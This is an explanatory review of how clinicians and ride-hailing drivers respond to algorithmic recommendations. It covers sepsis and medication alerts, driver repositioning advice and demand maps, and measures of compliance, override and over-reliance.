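# How clinicians and ride-hailing drivers use algorithmic recommendations: uptake, override and effects

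## How a recommendation reaches a clinician or a driver

Hospitals and ride-hailing platforms both use software that makes *recommendations*, which are outputs of an algorithm that a person may follow or ignore. In a hospital, a recommendation may be an alert about a deteriorating patient, a mark on an X-ray or a suggested diagnosis. On platforms such as Uber, DiDi and Grab, where passengers book rides through an app, it may be a map of busy areas or a message suggesting where a driver should wait for the next fare. The benefit of a recommendation depends on the person as well as the algorithm, since even an accurate warning is useless if nobody reads it. Researchers have studied clinicians far more than drivers, and much of what the public knows about drivers' tools comes from the companies that build them.

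### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a whole-body inflammatory response that causes organs to fail. It kills many of the patients who develop it, and its early signs resemble those of other illnesses, so hospitals have long wanted software that spots it in time to treat it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used it at a 285-bed American hospital.

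TREWS converts the measurements and history in a patient's electronic record into a sepsis risk score, using patterns from five years of data at three hospitals. It sends an alert only when the patient has both a high score and some indicator of organ dysfunction. The developers added the second condition because physicians wanted to be able to check a warning at the bedside. The alert leads to a page that lists the measurements behind the score, with stars beside the ones that counted most. There the physician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information comes in, and can also order treatment.

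Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every fifteen encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Many of the patients in the other 62% will not have had sepsis, and the dismiss button exists for such patients, so this figure does not measure stubbornness. The 11% of alerts without an evaluation are not an exact count of unseen alerts either, because a doctor may have read the alert, gone to the patient and started antibiotics without filling in the page.

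### A message to an idle driver

A driver who has dropped off a passenger and has no new request earns nothing. *Repositioning* means moving the empty car to a place where a request is more likely. *Real-world Ride-hailing Vehicle Repositioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the Chinese platform DiDi advised drivers on it.

After a driver has gone five to ten minutes without a trip, the algorithm picks a destination by estimating the income the driver can expect from each nearby area. The app then shows a message card with the destination and an arrival deadline. Once the driver acknowledges the card, turn-by-turn navigation starts. The system checks whether the car arrives in time and, if it does, displays a confirmation. The driver then either gets a trip request or keeps waiting.

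In DiDi's trials, drivers also received a reward for each move they completed. *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022), a survey whose first author worked at DiDi and then at Lyft, reports that following the advice is usually voluntary and that platforms often pay drivers to do it. A high rate of following may therefore reflect the payment as well as the driver's opinion of the advice.

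### Where a recommendation can fail

Recommendations to clinicians and drivers go through the same steps. The software computes a recommendation and displays it. If the clinician or driver notices it, they weigh it against what else they know, then follow it or do something else. What they do affects the patient or the driver's earnings. Any of these steps can fail, and the remedy depends on which one did.

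A recommendation can be flawed from the moment it is computed. The Epic Sepsis Model, which health systems around the world have deployed, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had picked up signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis, and an alert adds little once they do.

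The display itself also affects what drivers do. An outage at Uber once cut off the surge heatmap, a map of areas with temporarily higher fares, for some drivers in ten large cities. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* used the outage as a natural experiment and estimated that seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a real effect for a map that drivers are free to ignore.

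Most confusion about the evidence arises at the next step, noticing. An *override* happens when a person sees a recommendation and does something else, while *non-use* means that the person never opens, sees or consults it. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to workload and *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention after many useless alerts, as much as to the model's own failures. More generally, Henry and colleagues report that users of most clinical systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, unless the hospital has staff dedicated to responding. Clinicians probably never considered many of the unanswered alerts, so these numbers do not mean that they disagree with the software most of the time.

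The *compliance rate* is the share of recommendations that people follow, counting only the ones they see. It is hard to measure from drivers' routes, because a driver who studies a demand map and goes elsewhere takes much the same route as one who never opened the map. A driver who was already heading for the station and then got a message to go there also counts as compliant, even though the message didn't change the destination.

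### Forms of advice

Alerts and destination messages are only two of the forms that matter in these settings.

| Form | What the person sees | Override | Non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | A warning in the patient's record that asks for a response | Reading the warning and dismissing it | Clicking it away unread |
| Mark or score on an image | A box around a suspicious spot, or a number for the whole scan | Reporting the scan as normal despite the mark | Reading the scan without opening the software's results |
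| Language-model answer | Text in reply to a question | Reading the answer and deciding otherwise | Never asking |
| Demand map | Coloured areas where waits are short or pay is high | Looking at the map and driving elsewhere | Leaving the map closed |
| Destination message | A place and an arrival time | Reading the message and staying put | Leaving the message unread |
| Trip offer | A card with details of a trip and a short time to respond | Declining the trip | Letting the offer lapse unseen |

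Clinicians and drivers receive alerts, destination messages and trip offers without asking for them, but a language model answers only when asked, so its advice reaches only people who wanted it. Comparing them with colleagues who never asked can mislead, because the two groups probably already differed.

Demand maps pose a different difficulty because they name no single destination. Uber (2025) announced a Rides Heatmap for drivers across the United States, on which red, orange and yellow mark the areas where drivers have had the shortest waits and purple marks surge pricing. Yu, Ghulati and Eser (2025), in *Enhancing Uber's Guidance Heatmap with Deep Probabilistic Models*, describe an Uber map based on forecasts of hourly earnings, which updates every ten minutes and leaves out areas where earnings look high but vary too much. Such maps do not fully account for where the driver is or how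 long it would take to reach a coloured area, so a driver who ignores a red area half an hour away may be using the map sensibly.

### Advice and automatic action

Some systems make decisions without human approval. When a passenger requests a ride, the platform's matching software selects a driver, a process called *dispatch*. *Real-world Ride-hailing Vehicle Repositioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that DiDi's software reviews trip assignments about every two seconds and vehicle repositioning about every hundred seconds. Drivers have no say in who gets which request, but where the chosen driver can accept or decline, the offer is a recommendation based on an automatic decision. In a qualitative study of Uber and Lyft, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) looked separately at how drivers responded when algorithms assigned them work and when algorithms gave them information.

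Hospitals have automatic actions as well. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of a system that called the hospital's rapid response team by itself. The automatic calls went along with more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths. It is an encouraging association, but it is weak evidence about how clinicians treat advice, because nobody had to notice an alert or agree with it before the team set out. (The team still had to decide what to do when it arrived.)

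### When an alert is right

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, so it missed 18% of sepsis cases. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Clinicians notice this measure most, because they deal with the alerts and are not notified about the many patients the software correctly left unflagged.

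Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, depends on how common the illness is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 92%. It correctly flags 41 of the 50 and wrongly flags 76 of the other 950, so 35% of its 117 alerts are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 have sepsis, the same alert gives about 8 right warnings and 79 wrong ones, and its positive predictive value drops to about 9%.

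Before TREWS, the hospital that Henry and colleagues studied used an alert that fired whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by similar criteria had sepsis. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test even after the doctor had ruled sepsis out. Ignoring most of these alerts may have been reasonable. The 38% for TREWS is probably a better positive predictive value, but it depends on clinicians' judgement when they pressed confirm, so it is wrong to the extent that they misjudged patients.

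These measures have no real counterpart for advice to drivers, because a recommended destination is better or worse than where the driver would otherwise have gone, rather than true or false.

### Costs, feedback and whose goal the advice serves

When a clinician follows a wrong recommendation, or overrides a right one, the patient suffers the harm, and the clinician may face a complaint or a lawsuit. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), physicians ranked clear liability rules first among regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. A driver who follows bad advice bears the loss personally, in fuel and unpaid time.

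Clinicians often learn, at least roughly, what a patient had from test results and the course of the illness. This takes hours or days for sepsis and perhaps years for a small shadow on a scan. Treatment can make the answer unclear, because a patient who got antibiotics early and never became very ill may or may not have had sepsis. Still, clinicians learn the answer often enough to change their minds. In Henry and colleagues' interviews, clinicians said they would be persuaded to act on an alert before symptoms appeared by trial evidence, or by the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

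Drivers see the result of their choice within minutes, but it is weak evidence of whether a recommendation was good, because they never learn what the other district would have paid. Earnings also depend heavily on luck. Yu and colleagues list several sources of randomness in hourly earnings, including the wait for the first request, the length of the trip, and whether it ends somewhere with more work. They report that new drivers often need weeks of trial and error to understand their local market. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool to plan their schedules, starts from the same problem, that advice which is good on average can still lead to a wide range of results. A driver who follows such advice twice and has two slow evenings may think they have learned more about its quality than they have.

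The last difference is whose goal the advice serves. A sepsis alert serves roughly the same goal for the patient as the physician does, although some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed feared that regulators would use such systems to impose standard care against a doctor's judgement. On a ride-hailing platform, the goals can differ. Advice may aim to raise the individual driver's income, or to spread cars across the city so that passengers wait less and drivers as a group earn more. In the second case, the platform may send some drivers to places that are not the best for them.

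In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of system-wide advice on a large Asian platform. *Algorithm Aversion* notes that such algorithms can misalign incentives and confuse their intended users. The Rideshare Guy, an outlet for drivers, raised a similar concern when it asked whether Uber's new assistant helps drivers earn more or just steers them "where Uber needs coverage".

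### How widely people use these tools in 2026

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026, and 72% said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure, 81% reporting awareness or use of AI, also includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Much of the use has little to do with clinical recommendations. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, followed by paperwork. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and a physician whose hospital computes a risk score in the background may not think of it as AI.

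In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. The company is listed among the author affiliations on Henry and colleagues' paper.

There is no comparable survey of drivers, and the platforms publish figures on access more readily than on use. Grab (2026) launched a voice assistant in April that gives drivers in Southeast Asia real-time advice on efficiency and earnings, with release dates that vary by country. OpenAI (2026), which supplies the language models behind Uber Assistant, reports that Uber has 10 million drivers and couriers worldwide and that hundreds of thousands of its American drivers now have access to a test version of the assistant. It answers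 questions such as where to wait and whether the airport is worth the drive. OpenAI mentions strong repeat use but does not report how many drivers use the assistant or how many go where it suggests.

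## Measuring whether people follow advice and whether they should

A compliance rate does not show whether people were wise to follow the advice. To judge that, researchers have to know what the person would have decided alone, whether the algorithm was right, and whether the final decision was right. In most experiments, researchers learn what the person would have decided alone by asking for an answer before showing the advice.

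### The reliance table

*Over-reliance*, or automation bias, is following a wrong recommendation when the user could have decided correctly without it. *Under-reliance*, or algorithm aversion, is rejecting a recommendation that would have improved the decision. An override is *corrective* when the user rejects a wrong recommendation and decides correctly, and *harmful* when the user rejects a correct recommendation and decides wrongly.

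When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, each case can end in eight ways, because the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, counted these outcomes in seven clinical studies. In one study, medical professionals judged whether footage from a swallowed camera showed inflamed spots in the small bowel. They gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then answered again. They did this 4,480 times in all.

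| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Followed right advice that matched their own answer | 3,076 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Harmful override that also dropped their own right answer | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Corrective override | 336 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 61 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Advice corrected the person | 184 |
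| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Harmful override, through under-reliance | 350 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrective override that also fixed their own mistake | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice that matched their own mistake | 460 |

Clinicians' final answers matched the AI's advice in 3,781 of 4,480 decisions, a compliance rate of 84%. But in 3,536 of those, the clinician had given the same answer before seeing the advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from such cases. The clinician and the AI initially disagreed in 931 decisions, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer in 245 of them, or 26%.

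Researchers also disagree about which cases to include when calculating over-reliance and under-reliance rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted every wrong recommendation that ended in a wrong decision as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the clinicians counted above, the broader method gives an over-reliance rate of 61% and an under-reliance rate of 10%, while the narrower one gives 15% and 66%. Because the choice of method can reverse which error appears more common, figures from different experiments are hard to compare unless the method is known. The narrower method fits the definitions better because it leaves out mistakes that the advice did not cause.

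### When a person improves on the algorithm

Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *h* the share of its right recommendations that the person harmfully overrides, and *c* the share of its wrong ones that the person correctively overrides. The pair is right whenever the person accepts right advice or corrects wrong advice, so

accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose the algorithm is right 85% of the time, and the person overrides 10% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the algorithm gives 850 right recommendations, and the person overrides 85 of them, leaving 765 right answers. It gives 150 wrong recommendations, and the person corrects 60 of them. Together they are right in 825 cases, or 82.5%, which is worse than the algorithm alone, even though the person overrides wrong recommendations at four times the rate of right ones.

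To break even, the person has to correct as many wrong answers as they spoil right ones. In this example, that means correcting 85 of the 150 errors, or about 57%. In general, *c* must reach *ah*/(1 − *a*). The bowel study comes close to this example. The AI alone was right 80.8% of the time. Clinicians overrode 10% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones, so their final answers were right 80.3% of the time.

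The break-even point rises steeply as the algorithm gets better. With *h* still at 10%, a person has to catch 23% of the errors of an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. Once accuracy passes about 91%, catching every error is no longer enough, because the person spoils more correct answers than there are errors to catch. They can then improve on the algorithm only by overriding less.

Campagner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If people keep every answer on which they and the AI agree, someone working with an AI more accurate than they are will outperform it only if corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones. In three of the seven studies, clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using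 it did worse than the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. By their own counts, though, clinicians in those four studies lost accuracy mostly by ignoring the AI when it was right. Clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it against right advice between 59% and 84% of the time, while those whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice only 9% to 15% of the time.

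Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though a missed case of sepsis can kill and a false alarm may lead only to an extra blood test. Applying the formula separately to patients with and without the illness solves this problem. A clinician and an algorithm together can be safer than the algorithm alone despite being less accurate overall, if the clinician's overrides catch cases the algorithm missed but add more false alarms.

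### Why a raw override rate is uninformative

In the worked example, the person overrides 145 of 1,000 recommendations. With the same 14.5% override rate, the pair would be right 99.5% of the time if all the overrides were corrective and 70.5% of the time if all were harmful.

A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. In the three experiments of *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often. A hospital that tracked only overrides would see them rise in this situation, but could not tell whether its doctors had become better at spotting wrong advice or were just rejecting more advice overall.

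The compliance rate leaves out non-use, so a driver who opens a scheduling tool once a month and does what it suggests has perfect compliance but gets almost no benefit from the tool.

### Why followers and non-followers differ

Comparing the results of people who followed advice with the results of people who did not can mislead when the two groups of cases differ in difficulty. Suppose a physician handles 100 easy cases alone and gets 95 right, then asks a language model about 100 hard ones and gets 65 right. Accuracy is 30 percentage points lower with the model, but if the physician would have got only 50 of the hard cases right unaided, the model raised accuracy on those cases by 15 points.

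The bias can also make following advice look more beneficial than it is. A nurse who answers every alert promptly probably also checks on patients more often, and those patients may do better whether or not the alerts are any good. The same bias could affect DiDi's comparison of drivers who did and did not comply with its repositioning advice, and any study of taxi drivers who choose when to open a demand app. Analysts can adjust for recorded factors, such as a patient's age or a driver's experience, but not for a physician's unrecorded sense that a case is odd, which is often why the physician asks for advice.

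### Designs that deal with the problem

Researchers can randomly assign who gets advice. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 44 participants working without AI and 53 working with it completed 556 evaluations of written kidney cases. If analysts compare everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the tool, differences in diligence and case difficulty even out on average. This comparison measures the effect of *offering* advice, so a disappointing result may mean that the advice was poor or that few people looked at it.

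Under further assumptions, a trial can also show the effect of following advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines an effect for cases in which a person deciding alone would have disagreed with the algorithm but follows its recommendation after seeing it. Suppose access to the algorithm raises the share of correct decisions by 2 percentage points and switches 10% of decisions to the algorithm's answer. The share of correct decisions among those that switched then rose by 20 percentage points. This holds only if the tool affects results solely through those decisions and if seeing a recommendation never pushes anyone away from it.

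Trials can randomise people or cases. Randomising cases means that the same physician sees advice for some patients and not for others, which cancels out differences between physicians and requires fewer of them. But habits carry over from one patient to the next. Suppose that physicians who always see the advice eventually agree with it 20 percentage points more often than newcomers do, while those who see it for half their patients agree only 10 points more often. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, agreement grows whether the algorithm is right or wrong. If the algorithm is right 85% of the time, the missing 10 points of agreement reduce accuracy by 7 points, and the trial understates the benefit of full use by that much. If useless alerts wear people out instead, the trial overstates the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, 149 of them medical, and found that only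 51 of the 274 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

A phased rollout gives the tool to different people or hospitals at different, randomly chosen dates. Hospitals agree to this more easily because everyone eventually gets the tool, and the sites still waiting serve as a comparison group that helps separate the tool's effect from general trends such as a bad flu season. Wang and Baiocchi propose also withdrawing the tool from some people at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never had the tool gives its immediate effect, comparing long-time users with new users gives the effect of habit, and comparing people who have just lost it with people who never had it shows whether their unaided skill has changed. This design needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing over-reliance, it estimated the average benefit more accurately than randomising cases did only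 when there were more than about 175 decision-makers if the habit was strong, or more than about 3,700 if it was weak.

Randomising individuals gives unreliable results when they affect each other. Wang and Baiocchi mention physicians who share opinions of a tool or compete for intensive-care beds, and recommend randomising whole sites in such cases. The problem is even clearer with drivers, because those an app sends to the station take fares from those already there. A trial that randomised drivers within one city could show advised drivers earning more even if the advice had only shifted income to them from other drivers.

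Comparing a person's decisions with and without advice removes differences in skill between people. A radiologist can read the same scans both ways, some weeks apart, though they may remember some scans and may have learned from the advice. A driver's advised and unadvised shifts take place at different times, so comparing them also captures differences in market conditions.

Only the design that asks people for an answer before showing them the recommendation lets researchers fill in the whole reliance table, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review used it. It also lets researchers calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could have done by weighing both answers, a benchmark that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, which could explain some of the stubbornness that Campagner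 and colleagues counted. The design also differs from some clinical practice, since doctors don't have to record an opinion before they receive a sepsis alert.

The timing of the AI's advice seems to matter somewhat. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a forum post that reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised whether the AI or the clinician went first. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it, and the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The comparison is complicated because the AI that gave second opinions had already seen the clinician's diagnosis, and its own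 analysis shifted with that diagnosis.

An AI that is right 95% of the time errs only about twice in 40 cases, too seldom to estimate how often people catch its mistakes. Researchers therefore plant errors, and five of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers could set. Planted errors show whether a person can catch a particular mistake, but the combined score of person and AI then depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If a person overrides 10% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, working with an AI that is right half the time produces a score of 65%, compared with 50% for the AI alone. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same person lowers the score from 95% to 87.5%. This calculation assumes that people override at the same rates however often the AI errs, which is doubtful because frequent errors make people more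 wary.

Many of these experiments use written cases, which let researchers give hundreds of people the same problem with a known answer and plant errors without endangering anybody. But a written case contains facts its author has already judged relevant, whereas a physician with a real patient has to find them. Participants also have the advice in front of them and nobody interrupting, so written cases cannot measure non-use. Most participants in the wider literature are not professionals, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review used novices.

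### Do pairs beat the better of the two alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

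The average combines two opposite results. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the algorithm. That is plausible, but the arithmetic above would produce much the same split even if people were equally discerning in both tasks, because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that people can wrongly override.

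Those experiments mostly predate modern language models. The same team's successor project (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract data. By October 2026 it had pooled 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, and it drops to 0.20 without eight outliers. The benchmark is also slightly harsh, since choosing the better performer after seeing both scores rewards luck as well as ability. I² (a measure of how much results vary beyond chance) was about 94%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

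The medical evidence points the same way but is thinner. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely reach full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the pooled estimate was compatible with anything from a large decline to a thirtyfold improvement. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not consistently outperform it. A later experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used simulated consultations instead of written cases. It found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for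 either.

According to *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in JAMA that supervision by physicians may make AI less accurate, and that AI alone may soon give better care in several cognitive tasks. In terms of the formula, they expect harmful overrides to outnumber corrective ones. That becomes more likely as AI improves, and many of the models in their evidence are already out of date. But nearly all of that evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association took the position that physicians "have to be in the loop". Neither side has the figures needed to settle the dispute, which are how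 often physicians treating real patients override correct advice and how often they correct wrong advice.

A hospital could use a physician's judgment without giving the physician the last word. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a simulation that combined the diagnoses of physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The combined groups beat individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models tended to miss different things. To combine diagnoses this way, a hospital would have to collect the physician's diagnosis before showing the AI's, and then let a rule settle disagreements that physicians now settle themselves.

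## Alerts to clinicians and emergency dispatchers

Alerts usually reach people who are busy with something else, and clinicians dismiss a large majority of some kinds of alert. They are often right to do so, because most alerts are false alarms.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Some alerts follow a fixed rule. For example, prescribing software warns a doctor who orders a drug that the patient has a recorded allergy to. Other alerts depend on a risk score. The software recalculates the score as new measurements arrive and sends an alert when it passes a threshold. A hospital that lowers the threshold catches more true cases but also gets more false alarms.

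Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have a condition, and an alert for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The alert would go off for 16 of the 20 patients with the condition and 98 of the 980 without it. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 98 of the 114, or 86%.

A stricter threshold that lowered sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 97% would reduce false alarms from 98 to 29, but the alert would miss eight sick patients instead of four. That is about 17 fewer false alarms for each extra patient missed, which is a good trade only if the nurses would have spotted those patients anyway.

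In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed 37. A hospital that copies another's threshold may therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects.

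At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The alert had a higher specificity at MetroHealth in Cleveland (96%) than at Oregon Health & Science University (88%). But a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis in Cleveland (20%, compared with 26% in Oregon), because sepsis was less common among patients there (1.8%, compared with 6.4%).

These percentages count each hospital stay once, but staff have to deal with each alert separately. Wong and colleagues report that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found the same gap between patient-level and alert-level accuracy with the same model. About 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of individual predictions above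 the threshold were right. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which substantially reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Medication alerts

Some of the highest override rates are for prescribing alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

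Whether these overrides endanger patients depends on how good the alerts were. The 2025 review describes an academic medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review classed as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and brought back a more selective one with 75% fewer alerts. An override rate near 90% may therefore be reasonable, but only a chart review can show whether doctors dismissed the right alerts.

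Some alerts misfire because of how hospitals set them up. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists one that tells physicians to verify a patient's home medications even when the pharmacists have not finished their part. Another appears when an outpatient clinician merely opens a hospitalized patient's record. Even clinicians who trust the software would have no reason to follow these two alerts.

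The patient's history can also be a reason to override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. By the study's counts, they overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had already taken one of these painkillers and only 4% of the rest. If a patient has taken a drug without trouble, the doctor has some reason to continue it, though not proof that it is safe. Rheumatologists probably see many such patients, which may help explain their high override rate.

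Hospitals' override counts also include some responses that are closer to postponements. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, the clinician's chosen reason was to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Each is a sensible step before changing a drug, if the clinician then does it.

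### Is alert fatigue real?

Even fully attentive doctors would override most alerts if most alerts were useless, so high override rates alone don't establish alert fatigue, which is the usual explanation for them. To show fatigue, researchers need evidence that earlier alerts make clinicians pay less attention to later ones.

Some evidence fits the idea that each alert wears clinicians down. The 2025 review of medication alerts cites research by Ancker and colleagues, who found that providers paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. At the hospitals that used TREWS, a sepsis system in which clinicians confirm or dismiss each alert, clinicians were also less likely to respond promptly after a day with many alerts. But patients who set off many alerts often have complex conditions, and days with many alerts are often busy, so lack of time could produce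 the same pattern. TREWS users who had recently responded to an alert were also 22% more likely than others to respond promptly to the next one. They may have been keener on the system, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each alert wears clinicians down.

Override rates also don't always climb over time. For the painkiller warnings, the rate was 40% in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% again in 2024. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports steady responses over five months to COMPOSER, a sepsis alert for emergency nurses at the University of California San Diego. Nurses left about 5.9% of its alerts unacknowledged. But each nurse received only 1.65 alerts per month, so this result is weak evidence of how a doctor who gets 48 per admission would respond over time.

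Fatigue is probably real where alerts are that frequent, but these studies do not show how much of the overriding it explains. A trial could test this by randomly removing low-value alerts for some clinicians and checking whether they respond better to the useful ones that remain. If they do, removing low-value alerts protects patients. If clinicians already judge each alert on its merits, removing them is still worthwhile, but mainly because it saves time.

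### Sepsis systems

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites past results showing a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for admitted patients. The model relied partly on signs that doctors themselves suspected sepsis, including antibiotic orders.

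The second version, from 2022, is clearly better. The AUROC, a common measure of such models, is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. In the 2026 validation, the new model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For the patients the new model caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

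The 60% sensitivity is somewhat overstated, though, because the researchers followed the developer's advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan that removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the rest would have caught about 42% of all cases. The validation did not test whether patients fared better. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the old one.

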